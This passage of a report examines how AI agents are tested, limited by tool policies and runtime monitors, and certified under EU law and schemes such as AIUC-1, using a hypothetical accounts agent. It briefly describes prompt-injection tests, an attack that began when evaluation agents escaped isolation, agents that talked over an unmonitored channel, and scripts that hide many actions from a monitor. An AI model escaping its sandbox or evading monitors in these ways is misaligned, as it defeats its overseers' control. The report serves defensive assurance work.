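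Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, trace the difficulty to five assumptions of conventional software testing:

- Repeating a test gives the same or an equivalent result.
- Tests of components, with a limited set of integration tests, support conclusions about the whole system.
- Developers can state the requirements precisely.
- Testers can reproduce the operating conditions in a stable test set-up.
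- A system that is correct at release stays correct.

Agents weaken all five. The third is a problem even for a single agent, because an instruction such as "escalate appropriately" doesn't specify which actions would count as failures. Mirto and colleagues conclude that testers should assess the whole trajectory, including the order of tool calls and recovery from errors, as well as the final answer. They still see a use for the older methods. An ordinary software test, for example, is still the right way to check that the mail tool rejects a malformed address.

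A search of five databases for work on these problems published from January 2019 to March 2026 returned 4,767 distinct records. One reviewer narrowed these and 49 papers from other sources to 555 candidates, then to 262 papers. Each paper was assigned one main topic.

| Main topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Whether agents do their tasks well | 105 |
| Whether they stay within safe limits | 61 |
| How several agents behave together | 47 |
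| Whether outsiders can audit the evidence | 35 |
| Whether evidence stays valid over time | 14 |

Of the 47 papers on multi-agent systems, 36 contributed benchmarks and ten contributed ways to monitor agents as they run. None contributed an assurance case, which is a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence. None covered methods for detecting gradual change after deployment and deciding when to test again, though these matter most for a system that changes within days. So there are many ways to score a group of agents, but little work on how to use the scores to justify deploying it, or on how long that justification would hold.

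These counts measure how much researchers have published, not how good the methods are. One person alone decided which papers to include, and nobody checked a sample of the rejected ones. A second reviewer independently assigned topics to the 262 papers and agreed with the original labels on 86% of them. The two gaps in the work on multi-agent systems remained under the second reviewer's labels. The collection covers robots and vehicles as well as language-model agents.

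*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes a similar shortage where the stakes are much higher. It distinguishes between methods of producing evidence that are usable now, methods that nobody has yet validated for agents, and needs for which no candidate method exists.

### The test environment as a source of error

Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues reviewed, 175 used a simulated environment and 54 used a real one. Simulation protects outsiders, which is partly why the government institutes used simulated tools, but it replaces the people and systems that make the agent's work unpredictable. A simulated supplier does only what its designer thought of, or what another language model produces. A designer who never thought of a supplier changing its bank details halfway through a dispute won't test for it.

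Replaying old correspondence is more realistic, but it works only while the agent does what the clerk did. If the clerk asked for a corrected invoice and the agent instead offers to pay half, the correspondence contains no response to that offer, and the tester has to invent the supplier's replies from then on.

Simulated attacks can also be too easy to resist. In the joint exercise, some tools returned web pages or profiles containing malicious instructions. The agents sometimes copied these instructions as ordinary text and did not act on them. Such a run counts as a pass, but Seah and colleagues took it as a sign that the attacks needed a more realistic format. The pass is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would treat a well-made attack.

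A connected environment removes many of these errors, but a failure in the test can then harm someone who never agreed to take part. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began in a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were supposed to work alone. A tester who relies on isolation therefore has to test it before giving the agent any task that could do damage. For the accounts agent, this could mean trying to reach an outside address through each of its tools, including the web client, which can send data out by submitting forms even when the mail tool can't.

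### A staged plan for the accounts agent

Reid and colleagues address the weaknesses of any single test with four stages, each exposing the system to more real consequences than the last. Testers can therefore find the common failures while they are still harmless. The table applies the stages to the accounts agent, with illustrative conditions for moving from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Set-up | Possible harm | Condition for moving on |
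|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Invented invoices, a language model in the role of the suppliers, and a mail tool that only writes to a file | None outside the test | 300 clean runs on payroll tasks, and a separate round of adaptive attacks |
| Sandbox | The real software, last year's files with altered names and salaries, and no route to the internet | Little, if the isolation works | The agent's results match last year's books |
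| Pilot | Three real suppliers, with the owner's approval for every message | A bad message that the owner overlooks | 400 messages without a serious error |
| Full use with monitoring | All suppliers, with a weekly check of a sample and a way to stop the agent | Anything the agent has permission to do | None, but a major change sends the agent back to an earlier stage |

When stages disagree, the owner should find out why before going on. If the agent never mailed a confidential file in the simulation but tries to do so in the sandbox, the simulation left out something that matters, and its other results may be wrong for the same reason.

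The pilot could miss some problems because, as Reid and colleagues point out, close human oversight can hide those that appear only when people step back. The owner may correct small misunderstandings with suppliers without seeing them as failures, so it would help to record every correction. The owner may also begin to approve messages without reading them. The 2026 report suggests checking for this by inserting known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches.

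At ten messages a day, the pilot would take eight working weeks. If none of the 400 messages had a serious error, the upper limit on the serious error rate would be about 0.75%, provided the agent stayed the same throughout. An agent that installs a skill every Wednesday would not meet that condition. The owner would have to freeze its tools, skills and model for the whole pilot, or accept that the messages came from a series of slightly different agents.

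Larger organisations have a further difficulty, because their risk procedures often require a full list of a system's activities before approval. Reid and colleagues report that many open-ended systems never get beyond experiments as a result. One alternative they raise is to treat the agent more like an apprentice and expand its duties as evidence of good work accumulates. The comparison fails on accountability, because an employer can discipline an apprentice but has no equivalent sanction for an agent. Someone in the organisation would therefore have to answer for each new duty the agent received.

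## Can limits on tools and interaction make assessment possible?

Test results for the accounts agent may no longer hold when its model changes, but a limit enforced by separate software can stay in place. If the firm's mail server sends mail only to known suppliers, the agent can't mail the payroll to a stranger, whichever model it runs on and whatever skills it has installed. The assessor can examine the mail server instead of trying to predict everything the agent might write. The guarantee is narrow, since the agent could still send the payroll to a supplier, but it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Limits also help in theory. Some questions about access rights can't be settled by any algorithm in general, but they become decidable if the system can't create new subjects or objects.

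### A policy for every tool

In July 2026, Schneider and colleagues proposed the Dynamic Security Control Compositor, which checks a set of tools before an agent may use them and then tracks the data the agent touches. Each tool needs a written policy that states how sensitive its data can be, whether the tool can send data out, whether its data must stay inside the organisation, which network zones it may run in and how long a session may last. The policy also lists security controls from a US government catalogue and sets each one to "allow", "restrict" (which permits an operation but audits it) or "deny".

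Schneider and colleagues wrote 16 policies to cover their 32 tools. Three of the policies fit the tools of the accounts agent.

| | File reader | Mail tool | Web client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sensitivity | Confidential | Internal | Public |
| Direction of data | Internal only | Outbound | Outbound |
| Ban on sending its data out | No | No | No |
| A control set to "deny" | Information flow | Boundary protection | Boundary protection |
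| Longest session | 48 hours | 48 hours | 48 hours |

When an agent requests several tools, the compositor merges their policies into one for the whole session:

1. It looks for policies that contradict each other outright, such as one that keeps data inside the organisation and another that permits work on the public internet.
2. For each control, it takes the strictest setting that any tool has. A single "deny" outweighs any number of "allow" settings.
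3. It gives the session the highest sensitivity level of any tool. It rejects the set if a tool can send data out while the session's level is Confidential or above, or while any tool's policy bans sending. It also rejects the set if the tools have no network zone in common. In the strict mode, which is the default, every tool must also have the same level as the session. The looser mode skips that requirement.
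4. If the set can send data out and handles anything above Public, the compositor rejects it when a control on boundaries or information flow is at "deny".

Each rejection lists the tools and the control that caused it. Because every step keeps the strictest value, adding a tool can never loosen the rules for a session, but it can cause a previously approved set of tools to be rejected.

The compositor has to check the whole set at once, because checking tools in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose one tool may run in zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Every pair shares a zone, but no zone suits all three, so the compositor rejects the set. In the looser mode, step 4 can also cause a conflict that pairs don't reveal, although Schneider and colleagues say that only zones can. For example, a Public tool with a "deny" setting, a Public tool that sends data out and an Internal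 tool with neither property would pass every pairwise check but fail as a set of three.

### The accounts agent at the checkpoint

The compositor would reject the accounts agent in both modes. The strict mode would reject it because its three tools have three different levels, and the looser mode because the file reader brings in Confidential data that the other two tools can send out. Removing the file reader wouldn't help, because the mail tool fails step 4 when combined with any other policy in the catalogue. Read literally, step 4 would reject the mail tool even by itself.

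The compositor correctly found that the agent could disclose the payroll, but the firm now has no accounts agent. The owner would have to write finer policies to get one. One option is a new file reader that can open only the invoice folder, with all three tools set to the Internal level and "restrict" in place of "deny". These policies would pass in both modes. Payroll work would need a separate session without mail or web access.

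The text-only version of the invoice-matching skill would not affect the verdict, because the catalogue has a single policy for the tool that loads skills, whatever the skill's text contains. This is defensible, since text can only have effects through other tools. The compositor would reject the version that needs a shell in combination with the mail tool, because the catalogue's command-line tool is Restricted and its policy bans sending data out. This is more sensible than AIRQ's response, which was to give the agent a better rating after it gained a shell.

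The compositor looks up a label for each file or record as the agent opens it, and the session's sensitivity level can rise but never fall. If someone has left a payroll file in the invoice folder, and its label includes a ban on sending, the compositor will end the session no later than the agent's next attempt to send a message. Because the label applies to the whole session rather than to specific text, this blocks even a reworded summary of the salaries, but it also blocks legitimate replies to suppliers. A file marked Confidential without a ban on sending would not trigger the checks that end a session.

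Schneider and colleagues demonstrated this stage on three scripted scenarios. In one, an agent reads public documents, queries employee salaries and then tries to upload a file to the cloud, but the compositor blocks the upload. Under the policies in their own catalogue, however, none of the three agents should have passed the first check, because each combines a Confidential or Restricted source with an outbound tool. The scenarios therefore illustrate only the run-time checks, not how the two stages work together.

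### The cost in blocked combinations

Schneider and colleagues ran the first check on every pair and triple in the catalogue.

| | Number | Blocked in the strict mode | Blocked in the looser mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Triples of policies | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |
| Pairs of tools | 496 | 71.0% | 32.5% |
| Triples of tools | 4,960 | 90.7% | 47.4% |

These percentages count blocked combinations. They don't measure how much harm the compositor would prevent, because many of those combinations might never have caused any. They also don't measure how much useful work it would stop, because nobody may have wanted most of them.

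The rates also depend on how the policies are distributed. In the strict mode, 91 of the 95 blocked pairs failed because their levels differed. A firm that gave all its tools the same level would see far fewer rejections without being any safer. The higher rates for triples add little information, since the counts imply that every blocked triple contains a blocked pair. No conflict like the one over network zones arose in the test.

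Schneider and colleagues defend strict policies because a firm can notice and correct an unnecessary block but can't take back a leak. This argument is sound for a single decision, but over many decisions, frequent blocks give people a reason to loosen the policies. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that tool developers tend to prefer permissive policies. They propose that developers write the policies while a central security team sets minimum levels, though a small firm may have nobody to set them.

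### Rules that depend on earlier steps

The compositor's first check bars the file reader and mail tool from the same session even if the agent would have sent its mail before opening anything confidential. A rule that takes account of earlier steps can permit that order and block the reverse. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, call such rules "policies on paths". They write each rule as a function,

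π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1],

where A is the agent, P is the list of steps so far, s* is the action it proposes to take next, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The result is meant to be the probability that the action breaks the rule. A fixed tool list is the special case that considers only the agent and the type of action, and returns 0 or 1.

| Rule | What it considers | Result for the accounts agent |
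|---|---|---|
| Fixed tool list | Agent and type of action | 1 for any tool not on the list |
| Approval before outside contact | Agent, earlier steps and proposed action | 1 if it tries to send mail and nobody has approved |
| Limit on data leaving | Most sensitive data so far and proposed action | Higher for mail sent after more sensitive reading |
| Cap on steps | Number of steps so far | Rises steadily to 1 at the maximum |
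| Barrier between departments | Also the shared record | 1 if it holds one side's data and acts for the other |

For most rules, the software can avoid rereading the whole history by keeping a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far, the number of steps and whether a person has approved. It then combines the results into one score, 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, and uses it to allow, pause or block the action.

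If ten rules each return 0.05, the combined score is 0.40, so an action that scores low on every rule could still trigger a pause. The formula also treats the rules as independent, so if two rules react to the same fact, it is counted twice. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running new rules in a log-only mode before enforcing them. They report no experiments, and nobody yet has the data to show that a score of 0.40 means a 40% chance of a violation. Their example implementation comes from Kyvvu, a company where some of them work, and uses the scores as indications of severity.

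A rule that checks for an earlier approval can also fail when that approval is out of date. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000. It approves one for $4,800, but a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200 before the payment goes out. The team's software stores the facts behind each approval and withdraws permission if one of them changes. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, it found 15 approvals that later events had invalidated and stopped 14 of the actions in time. The comparison system was designed never to recheck approvals, so the replay shows that the software follows its specification, but not that it outperforms a system that checks again before acting. Some of the team work for a vendor of such controls.

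### Checking data-protection rules while an agent runs

In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) tested history-based rules that enforce four principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. An agent needs consent for purposes that rely on it, may use data only for purposes the firm has declared, may use only the kinds of data a purpose requires, and may not disclose a person's data after that person has asked for deletion. Their monitor, C-Trace, labels each message and tool call with its data and purpose, and blocks those that break a rule. A customer's claim to have consented doesn't change the result, because C-Trace relies only on the application's own consent record.

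The four case studies covered a shop assistant, an airline's customer service agent, a medical records agent and an agent that checks new bank customers. Each agent faced 400 attack conversations. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Kahani and colleagues set it up not to refuse requests so that they could measure the monitor alone.

Without a monitor, the shop assistant broke the consent rule in all 100 conversations designed to make it do so. With Presidio, a Microsoft tool that checks each message separately for personal data, it still broke the rule in 98. C-Trace stopped every violation in all four case studies and raised no false alarms, but only when every data label was correct. Kahani and colleagues say that this result follows from the design.

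They then deleted labels at random. The table shows the success rate of whichever kind of attack did best, counting only conversations where the agent would have broken the rule without a monitor.

| Case study | No labels lost | 10% lost | 25% lost | 50% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 0% | 5% | 18% | 38% |
| Airline | 0% | 7% | 22% | 37% |
| Medical records | 0% | 12% | 28% | 48% |
| Bank | 0% | 10% | 33% | 60% |

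Wrongly adding labels at a 10% rate caused the monitor to raise false alarms in up to 16% of ordinary conversations. The experiment drops labels at random, so it understates what an attacker could do by reusing a date format that the labelling software never recognises.

### Fixed lists, caps and structured messages

Some useful limits, such as a fixed list of tools and a cap on calls, need no labels. With three tools and at most five calls per task, the accounts agent has 363 possible sequences of calls (3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243), which an assessor could read in a day. The sequences show which orders of reading and sending are possible, but they don't cover everything the agent might do, because the content of each call still varies. A fixed list also rules out new skills that need new tools, and the cap stops some legitimate tasks halfway.

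Caps also limit the number of agents in a group. If an agent may start three workers that cannot start others, the system has at most four agents, compared with up to 364 if workers may also start three each, down to five levels of delegation. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting the number of sub-agents, the resources they use and how long each may run. A time limit also stops workers that would otherwise keep running after their supervisor has stopped.

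Limiting the number of rounds gives errors less time to spread. A false claim that would cause 38 new acceptances in round 20 would cause only about 2.5 in round 5. Reid and colleagues also advise shortening the conversation history that agents see, because false agreement tends to build up over many rounds.

Structured messages replace free text between agents with a form. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. With a form, the empty fields for departure airport and cabin class would have prompted the booking agent to ask. Forms also give the assessor something definite to check, but they can't guarantee a shared meaning. Two companies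 may fill in a "deadline" field but mean different things by it. A free-text comments field could also still contain private information, such as somebody's salary.

### What the limits depend on

Labels have to be correct and persist between sessions. The compositor's policy labels the command-line tool as internal only, which is true only if something else prevents the shell from opening a network connection. If the accounts agent saves a payroll summary in a new file, the software has to label that file too, or a later session could open it and mail it out.

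Enforcement also has to cover every route an action can take. Kaptein and colleagues note that an agent able to run code could contact a service directly instead of using the monitored tool. If the agent writes a script and runs it as one step, the monitor detects only one action, however many the script performs. They recommend restricting code execution or confining it to a controlled environment. Bhadane and colleagues' guarantee does not cover actions their software cannot observe. The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation communicated through a channel of this kind.

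Finally, somebody needs the authority to enforce the rules on every agent. The owner has it over the accounts agent but not over the tax service's agent. Kaptein and colleagues note that if an outside service supplies only logs, the firm can check actions after they happen but can't prevent them. The firm also can't enforce its sensitivity labels once data reaches another company. How to extend Kaptein and colleagues' method to several organisations remains an open problem in their paper.

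Reid and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a purchasing agent that may spend up to $20,000. During a long negotiation, its principal notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Inside one organisation, the principal could have cancelled the order, but here the seller has already accepted it, so the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

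A firm dealing with outside agents can still control what its own agent reads, sends and agrees to, even if it knows nothing about the others. For open environments, Reid and colleagues suggest assuming that any counterparty may be hostile and restricting one's own agent accordingly. Such limits can cap the firm's direct losses, but they don't support an assessment of the whole system, because the other agents can use the firm's messages in ways the firm neither sees nor controls.

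### When a narrower system is enough

Many tasks don't need open-ended composition. The customer-facing agents that Reid and colleagues saw in use turn submitted documents into structured data, or use a company handbook to answer questions and decline when they find no relevant source. Often only one agent is active at a time. Most of the agent start-ups they knew of also supply tightly scoped products. Reid and colleagues were unsure what a highly autonomous agent could usefully do when dealing with customers, and they advise firms to consider a fixed workflow before choosing an agent.

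This is reasonable evidence that narrow systems can be worth paying for. It is weaker evidence that they are sufficient, because the same report describes organisations restricting an agent's actions until it fits a conventional risk assessment. Firms' deployments therefore partly reflect what their risk departments will approve. Reid and colleagues observe that this practice confines agents to more procedural work. Nobody has measured the value of the uses that firms give up.

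Narrow systems do have an advantage in testing. Reid and colleagues recommend containment tests, in which a person takes the place of the model and tries to break out of the restrictions. If a skilled tester with full control of the accounts agent's tools can't get a message to an unknown address, the result applies to whichever model the firm uses, until the tools or the mail server change. The result still depends on the tester's skill, since a future model might find a route that the tester missed.

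For the accounts agent, the owner could remove the web client, fix the list of skills, limit mail to known suppliers and keep the payroll in a folder the agent can't open. The agent could then no longer look up a supplier's new address. If 3% of its 200 weekly tasks need something these limits rule out, the owner would have to do six tasks a week. At ten minutes each, that is an hour's work, which a small firm might well accept to keep its payroll out of the agent's reach.

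## Can a system that keeps changing be certified?

The accounts agent is easier to certify once the owner has restricted it, because the firm can then state in a few lines what the agent can do. A certificate needs a defined object, requirements for that object, evidence that the object meets them, and a rule for when the certificate lapses. When a system keeps changing, the object and the lapse rule are the hardest of these to specify. If a certificate describes its object only as "the accounts agent", nobody can tell whether it still applies after the agent gains a new skill on Wednesday.

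### Three things a certificate could cover

A certifier could examine a frozen configuration, an enforced operating limit, or the process by which the firm manages its agents. The table shows how each option would apply to the restricted accounts agent, which has no web client and can mail only known suppliers.

| Object | Requirement | Evidence | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen configuration: Monday's model, tools, skills and settings | At most 1% of tasks end with one supplier's data going to another | 300 clean runs | Any part of the configuration changes |
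| Enforced limit: the mail server and the agent's permissions | No data can reach anyone except known suppliers | Attempts by a skilled tester to break out | The mail server, the permissions or the tools change |
| Management process: the firm's rules for skills and partners | A named person reviews every skill before use | Review records and interviews | A fixed period ends |

Suppose the owner reviews and adds the text-only invoice-matching skill on Wednesday, the tax service replaces the model behind its agent on Thursday, and the accounts agent's own model changes on Friday. The certificate for the frozen configuration lapses on Wednesday. It rested on the most direct evidence about how the agent handles suppliers' data, but the owner could rely on it for only two days. The firm could keep the certificate valid by refusing all changes, but it would have to refuse security fixes too, and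 the tax service would still replace its model.

The certificate for the enforced limit is still valid at the end of the week, because none of these changes opens a new route out of the firm. Adding a skill that needed a shell would invalidate the certificate. The certificate doesn't cover what the agent sends to suppliers on the list.

The certificate for the management process also remains valid. It lasts longest but gives the owner the least information about any particular leak. A firm can follow its review rule perfectly and still approve a bad skill. If the agent had installed the skill by itself, that would have broken the firm's rule, but the certifier might not have found out until the next audit.

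### What EU law requires when a system changes

The EU AI Act requires conformity assessment for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, but only if the product needs an assessment involving an independent "notified body", according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines*. A system can also be high-risk because of its use, and the uses listed in an annex to the Act include recruitment, credit and law enforcement. For most of the listed uses, the provider (roughly, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) carries out the assessment itself, so the result is closer to a maker's declaration than to a third party's certificate.

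Whether EU law treats an agent as high-risk depends on what it is used for, not how it is built. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that processes invoices as high-risk only if it assesses creditworthiness, so the accounts agent needs no conformity assessment. Nannini and colleagues also think that agents sold purely as software probably fall outside the EU's general product safety rules. The Cyber Resilience Act covers their security against intruders, but not harm they cause in normal operation. If that reading is right, no EU product law requires anyone to show in advance that the accounts agent won't mail a confidential file by mistake.

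The start dates for the high-risk duties have also moved, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and notes that the Act's transparency rules kept their date of 2 August 2026. Those rules include telling people when they are dealing with an AI system.

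A high-risk system already in use needs a new assessment if it undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) of the Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

The outcome then depends on which changes count as foreseen. Nannini and colleagues require the provider to have foreseen, tested, documented and risk-assessed the behaviour. A provider therefore can't cover every possible change by writing that its agent "may install any skill", because nobody can test a skill that doesn't exist yet. The table applies their three categories to a hypothetical agent, similar to the accounts agent, that a lender uses to assess loan applicants.

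| Change while the agent runs | Category | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| It calls documented tools in a new order | Anticipated adaptive behaviour | No, if the assessment covered such behaviour |
| It retrieves an applicant's earlier letters | Anticipated adaptive behaviour | No, on the same condition |
| It adjusts its model's weights after staff correct it | Continuous learning | Possibly, unless the provider foresaw and tested it |
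| It combines its web client and file reader to judge applicants by their social media | Emergent drift | Hard to decide |
| Its memory of past cases slowly shifts who gets approved | Emergent drift | Hard to decide, and hard to notice |

Open-ended tool composition can count as anticipated behaviour or as emergent drift. Choosing tools from a documented catalogue is part of the assessed design, but combining them in a new way can take the agent into a use that nobody documented. A provider that records only which tools the agent has will miss this drift, because the catalogue stays the same.

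The European Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding manual, sets out an older EU product law test for software updates. An update makes a product legally new if three conditions are met: the update changes the product's functions, type or performance in a way the risk assessment did not anticipate, it changes the hazard or raises the risk, and someone then supplies the product or puts it into service. This test suits updates that arrive on a known date, but is hard to apply to an agent whose memory shifts over six months, because the change has no single date and nobody supplies the agent a second time. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

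Nannini and colleagues propose that providers save versioned snapshots of the agent's tool catalogue, memory and policies, continuously compare its behaviour with the assessed baseline, and reassess it when the difference exceeds a set threshold. Without snapshots, a provider can't distinguish drift from ordinary variation between runs. But someone still has to choose the threshold, and Nannini and colleagues concede that validated methods for measuring drift in multi-agent systems don't yet exist.

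They concluded in April 2026 that a high-risk agent cannot lawfully go on the EU market if its provider can't trace its drift. They described this as the current legal position, but since the postponement it is a forecast about the end of 2027, at least for the listed uses.

There is still little official guidance on agents. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the draft treats linked systems as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and does the same for agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. A lender therefore couldn't avoid the rules by splitting a credit decision among five agents that each do something harmless. The guidelines won't be binding, although Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are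 High-Risk* predicts that authorities will use them as a benchmark. They cover which systems are high-risk and leave open when drift becomes a substantial modification.

### Who is the provider when several firms build the system?

The lender's agent might run on one company's language model, inside another company's software, with tools from a third. Nannini and colleagues distinguish the model from the system, which are regulated separately. The model's developer has duties for the model, such as supplying technical documentation. The company that sells the agent is the system's provider and must account for the model's known limitations when it manages risk. The lender is a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system.

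These roles can change under Article 25. A deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, makes a substantial modification to it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the small firm that owns the accounts agent installs a skill that scores individual customers before offering them credit, the firm could become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties a software company would have.

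Responsibility is less clear if the agent installs that skill on its own. Article 25 applies to whoever makes the change, but an agent can't hold legal duties. The owner could argue that the seller built an agent that extends itself, and the seller could reply that the owner left the marketplace switched on. Sellers have a reason to settle this in advance because they must also assess reasonably foreseeable misuse. Nannini and colleagues describe two options for a general-purpose agent platform. The seller can exclude high-risk uses in both its contracts and its software, or design the platform for the strictest rules that any foreseeable use would trigger. The first option amounts to an enforced limit, so the credit-scoring skill would not run.

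### AIUC-1, a certificate for the agent itself

Firms that want a certificate for an agent outside the high-risk category have to use private schemes. One is AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. An outside auditor collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate. Audits are annual, with technical retests every quarter. Sensiba, which is provisionally accredited as an auditor, says the auditor has to review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts.

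This is much better evidence than most buyers have now. A questionnaire about company policy can't replace running the agent and inspecting how the vendor has set it up. The evidence still has the usual limits of testing with a fixed set of attacks. Zeltser adds that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society.

The weak point of an AIUC-1 certificate is its scope. AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which agent to certify, with which tools, data flows and deployment context. The maker of the accounts agent could certify a version with three tools and no marketplace, then sell it to a firm that turns the marketplace on. Both companies would be acting honestly, and the certificate would be accurate, but it would not cover the system the firm uses. Zeltser advises buyers to check the report for the exact agent, tools, model versions and data flows,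 because a vague scope usually means the certificate doesn't cover what they will use.

A quarterly retest is frequent for a certification scheme but slow for an agent of this kind. If the accounts agent changed five times a week, it would change 65 times between retests. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says certification typically takes four to eight weeks, during which the agent would change another 20 to 40 times. A retest would find a fault that was still present, but a fault that appeared at a random time would have been there for about six weeks on average. Zeltser also notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask separately for the latest retest results.

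Critics object most to the number of roles AIUC has. It writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. According to Schellman, AIUC's team also does the first assessment of what a client lacks. Zack Korman, whose criticism Zeltser reports, argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Vendors also choose their own auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business.

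AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money. Rating agencies had no such stake in the bonds they rated. Co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk" and that insurers can often make clients take particular steps.

The reply is sound to the extent that AIUC bears the losses. If a partner insurer paid the claims and AIUC earned a commission, a lenient certificate would cost AIUC much less. An insurer can also protect itself through higher prices, low payout limits and exclusions, none of which makes an agent safer. The insurer must also be able to price the risk. Nannini and colleagues point out that pricing fails when a system's risk changes faster than insurers can update their models, and they see this as one reason traditional insurers have excluded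 AI from many policies. Claims records would help settle the dispute. If certified agents caused fewer losses than similar uncertified ones over several years, the overlap of roles would matter less.

### Certifying the organisation, or the level of autonomy

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for the process an organisation uses to manage AI. Accredited certification bodies audit organisations against it, so the firm that certifies doesn't also write the requirements. Zeltser recommends that buyers look for both ISO 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates, since the first covers the management around the agent and the second covers the agent.

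ISO 42001 can't replace the EU's assessment. Once the EU has formally listed a European standard written for the AI Act, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Following ISO 42001 gives no such presumption. Nannini and colleagues say this is because ISO 42001 manages risks to the organisation, while the planned European standard for quality management concerns risks to people outside it. A payroll leak, for example, harms employees as well as the firm, and a process designed to protect the firm might give too little weight to the harm to employees.

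Other international standards were written for single systems. Under ISO/IEC 42005, which covers impact assessment, an organisation should identify everyone its system affects. When an orchestrator delegates to other agents, each of them may affect further people, and the standard has no method for tracing these effects from agent to agent.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a certificate with a different object, the amount of user involvement built into an agent. They define five levels by the user's role:

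- Level 1, operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- Level 2, collaborator: the user and the agent share the planning and the tasks, and the user can take over at any time.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences.
- Level 4, approver: the user's main role is to approve what the agent proposes.
- Level 5, observer: the user watches.

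A third party would issue an "autonomy certificate" stating an agent's level, so that other developers and agents would know what to expect. For instance, the tax service could accept filings only from agents at level 4 or below.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capabilities and tools. This could make the certificate durable, since the accounts agent could gain ten skills and remain at level 4 as long as the software still asked for approval. For the same reason, the certificate would be a poor guide to danger. An agent that asks before each bank transfer may be able to empty an account, while one that does arithmetic without supervision is nearly harmless despite being highly autonomous.

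The lapse rule would also need care because a user who clicks "always allow", as with OpenClaw, makes the agent more autonomous than its design. A certificate based on that design could be wrong within a day of installation. In systems with several agents, Feng and colleagues count an agent that makes a request as a user, so a level 4 certificate would not guarantee that a person approves anything. The scheme remains a proposal, and Feng and colleagues offer only early ideas for measuring an agent's level.

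### When a failure crosses organisations

Suppose the tax authority fines the firm for a wrong figure in its tax return. The accounts agent had used a marketplace skill to match the invoices and sent the totals to the tax service's agent, which filed the return. The tax service had replaced its model the day before.

| Record | Who holds it | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| The totals sent, and the skills installed at the time | The firm | Whether the figure was wrong before it left |
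| The totals received, the model version and the return as filed | The tax service | Whether its agent changed the figure |
| The files in that version of the skill | The marketplace | Whether the skill was faulty |
| Dates of changes to the underlying models | The model developers | Whether behaviour could have shifted that week |

No one holds all four. AIUC-1 calls for logs that support incident investigation, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, but a certified vendor can produce only its own. Under singular governance, one organisation could collect everything it needs from its own systems. In a federated deployment, the firm loses what Reid and colleagues call "unilateral reach" and depends on the shared agreement for access to the tax service's logs. In an open environment, there may be no agreement, and the counterparty may be impossible to identify.

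The firm can be responsible even if nobody finds the cause. Nannini and colleagues cite February 2026 guidance from Spain's data protection authority that an agent's autonomy does not displace legal responsibility for handling personal data.

Tracing a failure also requires each company's records to identify agents reliably. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, which set out plans for industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a paper about identity and authorisation by 2 April. It promised guidelines later, but the announcement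 contained no requirements that a certifier could apply.

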